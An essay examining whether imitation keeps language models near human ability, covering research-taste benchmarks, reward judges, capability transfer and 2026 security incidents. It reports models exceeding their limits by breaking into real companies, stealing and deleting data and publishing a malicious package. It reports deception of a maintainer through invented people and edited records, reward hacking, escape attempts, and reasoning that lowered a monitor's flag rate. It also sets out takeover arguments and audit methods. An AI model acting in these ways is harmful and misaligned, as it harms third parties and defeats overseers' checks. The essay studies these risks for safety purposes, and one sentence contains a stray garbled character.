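Judgement about research is harder to test, because it can take years to find out whether a question was worth asking. TASTE, a benchmark from Anthropic, uses expert opinion instead. Claude Opus 4.6 generated proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers said which they preferred. The model being tested has to predict their choice in 92 pairs of proposals. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time.

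A test like this can't show that a model has better judgement than the experts, because a model that disagreed with them for good reasons would lose marks. A model could beat 77% by predicting the experts' shared view better than any one of them does, much as the chess models outplayed their individual teachers. With only 92 pairs, though, a score of 77% has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

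Evidence on long-range planning is weaker still. In Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Opus 4.7 Part 2* that Claude Opus 4.7 reached $10,937, compared with $8,018 for the previous version. With less effort allowed for thinking, it reached only $7,971. Models are evidently improving at this, but without a human score we can't tell how they compare with a competent shopkeeper, and the simulated customers may be easier to please than real ones.

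The best comparison with people is still from long programming contests, where the top human contestants kept improving after two of the agents had levelled off. But even there a program scored every attempt, and a company or government has to plan without that help.

### Training with judges, rubrics and delayed results

Developers can try to extend reinforcement learning to such tasks by replacing the verifier with something less exact, such as a model that reads and scores each answer. Training that model on human preferences brings back the human ceiling, as in Silver and Sutton's example of the cake recipe.

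A judge's errors also matter more as training continues. Suppose the errors are unrelated to the real quality of the answers, and both follow bell curves with the same standard deviation. If training favours the answers with the highest scores, then on average only half of their lead over the average answer is real quality. If the errors have twice the standard deviation of quality, only a fifth of the lead is real. The result is worse if the model finds a trick that reliably fools the judge, as search programs do with faulty verifiers.

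Hackenburg and colleagues' data suggest that one such trick could be making many claims quickly, whether or not they are true. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Rewarding a model for convincing people like these would therefore teach it this trick and do little to make its claims true.

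A written rubric is harder to fool than a single overall impression because it scores specific criteria. FrontierCode uses such a rubric, and a developer could use a similar one as a reward. But a rubric contains only the criteria its writers thought of. If it requires reusing an existing piece of code, a better design that replaces that code gets zero. A model could also satisfy the wording of a criterion without serving its purpose, for instance by adding tests that never catch a bug.

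Expert answer keys have the same weakness. If Chandra and colleagues had used their original solutions as the answer key in training, they would have penalised Astra for correct answers. People can correct some of these mistakes with AI's help. For example, one of Cognition's auditing agents found a security flaw in code that a project had already accepted.

The third option is to wait for the result. A Brier score compares forecasts with outcomes rather than with human opinion, so it sets no human ceiling, but learning from it is slow. Suppose two forecasters predict events that each have a 70% chance of happening, and one always says 70% while the other says 60%. The中 better forecaster's score is ahead by only 0.01 on average, while luck moves the difference by about 0.09 on each question. It takes about 340 independent questions to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. That is practical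 for questions that resolve within weeks. A developer who wanted to compare two approaches to five-year plans would have to test hundreds of plans and wait five years for the results.

Results can be gamed too, since a forecaster with enough influence could make its own predictions come true.

### Whether skill carries over from mathematics and code

These substitutes would matter little if training on mathematics and code also improved judgement elsewhere, and there is some evidence that it does. In Karan and Du's comparison, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised a model's scores in programming and science. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the skill of combining functions carried over to a different task.

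Other results suggest the opposite. Lowering the temperature of Karan and Du's base model alone produced nearly 90% of the gain in programming and about 60% of the gain in science, so most of the improvement didn't require learning anything from mathematics. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that skills did not carry over to a setting that was almost absent from pretraining. McFadyen and colleagues gave their models more room to think, which helped in expert mathematics but hardly at all in medicine.

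A model that does well on one task can do worse on another, even a closely related one. The model SWE-2 came third of eight on the previous version of FrontierCode, with 50.0%, but sixth on the new version, with 23.9%. The contrast is sharpest in physics, where Astra can do nearly any calculation a specialist sets but apparently can't yet choose which calculations are worth doing.

All the experiments for and against transfer used tasks that could be scored, so they provide little evidence about strategy or taste. Forecasting ability rose steadily while developers were training models heavily on mathematics and code, but the models also gained newer knowledge and better search tools over the same period, and nobody has separated the effects. Practice on checkable problems most likely improves the checkable parts of other work, such as calculating, finding errors and following a long argument.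 Those skills help a strategist, but they don't supply the judgement needed to choose a plan.

### Which dangerous abilities a program can score

The abilities that matter most for a catastrophe differ greatly in how easily a computer can score them.

| Ability | What a program can score | What remains hard to score |
|---|---|---|
| Computer intrusion | Whether the attack got in | Staying hidden for months |
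| AI research | Running time, prediction error, test results | Which questions are worth asking |
| Manipulation | Donations, clicks, stated opinions | Lasting influence over a particular person |
| Long-term strategy | Results in a simulation | Whether a plan will work in the world |

Computer intrusion is the task most like Go, because a developer can copy a network, hide a file in it and let a model try thousands of times to break in and find the file. Models are therefore least likely to stay near human ability at this task.

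Much of AI research is also easy to score. METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may be smaller for the parts of research that depend on taste.

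Practicing manipulation requires real people, which makes it slower and more expensive, but a company with millions of users could measure their reactions every day. Models have already outperformed skilled human persuaders in short text conversations without needing better arguments, so a limit on the quality of each message gives little protection.

A ceiling near human level is most plausible in long-term strategy, where results are few and slow to arrive, judges disagree, and simulations leave out much of what decides whether a plan succeeds. But people learn strategy under the same conditions, mostly from a single lifetime of experience, so the human level, where a model would have to stop, may not be very high.

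## Whether a ceiling would make AI safe

If imitation did keep language models near the level of the best people in each field, that limit would make them safe only if people at that level could do little harm or others could reliably stop them. In 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations using skills that many people have.

### Break-ins that took no superhuman skill

Anthropic assessed four such incidents in September 2026. In each, a model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, a security test in which it has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open.

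Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the company was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

Claude Mythos 5 put in the most effort. It set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to register an account, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. The model tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked a security company's credentials, which the model used to get into the company's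 database.

None of this took exceptional ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models relied on basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex vulnerabilities. The two victims the company had reached by then had not noticed the attacks.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, though its assessment of the Opus 4.6 case was provisional. It also found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise. It blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models explained away evidence that they were on the real internet.

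In August, the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described a separate case that did involve deception, in tests where the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs. Con artists use the same methods of deception, so a ceiling at human level would not have ruled out this behavior.

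### Many copies at high speed

A human-level model could also do far more work than a person. If a large commercial model typically produces 50 tokens a second, and a token averages about three quarters of a word, one copy writes about 2,250 words a minute. The debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments wrote about 34 words a minute.

OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes question. At 50 tokens a second each, that many copies would write about 32 billion words a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day reads 120,000 words, so reading everything would take about 270,000 people.

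Writing speed overstates how much sooner the copies would finish a job. Suppose a project takes a person eight years of thinking and two years of waiting for experiments. A copy that thinks 66 times as fast still needs just over two years, and adding more copies doesn't shorten the wait. Copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots, so 10,000 of them would probably explore fewer ideas than 10,000 people with different training. But when a task involves little waiting, speed alone can decide the outcome. The persuasive AI beat coached debaters when it ran at its own speed, but only tied with them when limited to human speed.

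Numbers also matter because large conspiracies among people tend to fail. If a plot needs 100 people, and each has a 2% chance of refusing or talking, there is only a 13% chance that none of them will. Copies of the same model would probably make similar choices, so perhaps all or none of them would refuse. They may also cooperate without anyone planning it. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

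A model with expert skill in every field needs fewer accomplices. Suppose a plan has six steps, each in a different field. A person with a 50% chance of success at each step has a 1.6% chance of completing the plan, while a model with a 90% chance at each step has a 53% chance. The model doesn't have to be better than a specialist at any step. A team of six specialists could do as well, but someone would have to recruit them.

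### Building a successor

Models limited to human ability by imitation could still build systems that exceed it. The people who designed AlphaGo Zero could not have beaten it at Go. Models as good as those researchers, running in large numbers, might design a system that learns from results and need not stop at the human level. Cotton-Barratt expected progress to be slower if such methods replaced imitation, but that expectation depends partly on whether people or models do the research.

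METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research, and concluded in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. That conclusion is not evidence that the risk was high, but a later METR study suggested that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research.

How soon a successor could arrive depends on how much of it has to be new. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the main discoveries behind today's models, from neural networks in the 1950s to the transformer (the design behind language models) in 2017 and long reasoning in 2024. A successor that kept the transformer and changed only the training would be a much smaller step than one that started again from basic neural networks.

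Steven Byrnes doubts that language models will find their own successor, but he expects catastrophe anyway. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that imitation gives language models a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge, and that the human brain shows a better learning algorithm is possible. People invented farming, science and computers without anyone to copy. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children did in Nicaragua, but a language model trained only on ungrammatical text would never produce grammatical text.

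Byrnes expects someone to discover an algorithm of this kind, probably within 5 to 25 years. Like AlphaZero, it would have to reach human level without copying humans, and he thinks the same process would soon take it much further. He guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. He also thinks a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train it. If so, tens of thousands of groups could train one, and rules for large data centres would hardly help.

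In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that AI will become dangerous whether or not imitation limits what language models can do. He thinks language models are fairly decent because they imitate people, who mostly are. But he argues that a system that goes far beyond human knowledge has to choose actions by their consequences, and by default it will use any means that work. If told to make people happy, it might drug them. If imitation does limit language models, he expects developers to replace them with such a system. If it doesn't, he thinks that will be because developers have turned language models into one.

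A commenter replied that a model that starts by imitating people might keep human-like goals as further training makes it more capable. Anthropic's experiments partly support both sides. The company built a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A version of Claude trained to exploit flaws in its reward carried out the attack in 38% of runs, but none of the eight ordinary models tested did. So training on outcomes can make a model ruthless, but the effect depends heavily on what the training rewards.

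In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* saying that he regretted the word "plateau". He pointed out that chess programs keep getting better and still won't take over the world. He now says that language models may keep improving at some things while remaining bad at others that matter more. That view is compatible with the year's mathematical results. But in 2025 he used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a simple, valuable idea can go undiscovered for a long time, and a language model has since helped to prove the hypothesis. This makes it harder to believe that such models will remain only tools in the search for a new kind of AI.

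His estimates of speed are guesses. The brain shows that a better algorithm exists, but not how quickly anyone could turn an early version into something superhuman. But if he is right about the 30 person-years and wrong about language models, 10,000 copies working at human speed could do that much work in six hours, although the experiments would take longer.

### Abilities that a test can miss

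Byrnes cites papers by Yue and colleagues and by Karan and Du as evidence that language models get their abilities mainly from imitation. If reinforcement learning mostly draws out what a base model can already do, that supports the idea of a ceiling, but it also means a model may have dangerous abilities that rarely appear until someone draws them out.

Suppose a model can complete a certain attack once in 1,000 tries. In a safety test that allows 20 tries, the attack has only a 2% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who makes 5,000 attempts and can check each one automatically has a 99% chance of getting one that works. The model has the same abilities in both cases.

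Further training can make such an ability reliable, sometimes with very little data. Wang and colleagues doubled a small model's mathematics score by training it on one problem, largely because it learned to answer in the expected format, so the first test had understated what the model could do. Karan and Du came close to the results of reinforcement learning without training the model further. A developer can block further training on its own servers, but not once other people have the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

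Testers can use these methods too. If the base model already has an ability, a developer can look for it before release by giving the model many tries and some extra training. This works best for abilities that a program can score, such as computer intrusion. It is much less useful for manipulation or long-term planning, where neither testers nor attackers can quickly recognise success.

Testing a model's full ability carries its own risks. AISI had switched off the filters against misuse and allowed internet access to find out the most the models could do. A model might also hide what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers strong covert abilities unlikely in its models, but lists among its limitations that these abilities may be stronger than the company believes, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

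### What people could still check

The case for human oversight is strongest if the ceiling is real. When a model is no better than the best people, some expert can judge each thing it does, and auditors can check a sample instead of reading all 32 billion words. Suppose they check a random 1% of the copies' actions and recognise any sabotage they see. They would then have a 95% chance of catching sabotage that takes 300 actions. At the speeds above, reading that 1% would take 2,700 people, which a large company could afford. The same audit might be worthless against a superhuman system, because the auditors wouldn't understand the actions they were checking.

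Ordinary checks worked in 2026. PyPI's security systems removed Mythos 5's package in less than an hour. In the AISI case, the human maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public, suspicious of the code, opened it only in an isolated environment. But AISI thought the margin was sometimes narrow, and an audit of 1% of actions will usually miss an attack that takes only one action. Checking can also fail when the work is correct, as with a proof that people certified by computer before anyone understood it.

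A near-human system's plans should also be easier to follow, particularly if it reasons in ordinary language. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then talked itself into believing the internet was a simulation, partly because the date was 2026. Researchers could read all of this, but in July Anthropic largely accepted the model's explanation and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

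By September the company had changed its mind. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points within the incident and edited the evidence to make the real internet easier to recognise. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

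Written reasoning can make oversight worse. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. Plans in plain language still help investigators a great deal, but a monitor has to judge the model's actions as well as its stated reasons.

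Gradual change has the best evidence in its favour. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In another set of tests, Mythos 5 tried to escape its restricted environment in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic also built monitors that stop such behaviour as it happens. The newer models may have behaved better partly because they recognised that they were in simulations, but a few months were evidently enough to make some progress on a problem nobody had solved in advance.

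That progress depended on people noticing the problem and giving it priority. Anthropic left some exercises that teach a model to respect limits out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because employees found the version without them more usable, and it now calls that a mistake. The company's first search for incidents like the Opus 4.6 break-in in January missed it. Anthropic found it only in August, after coming across more transcripts of runs with internet access while gathering material for METR.
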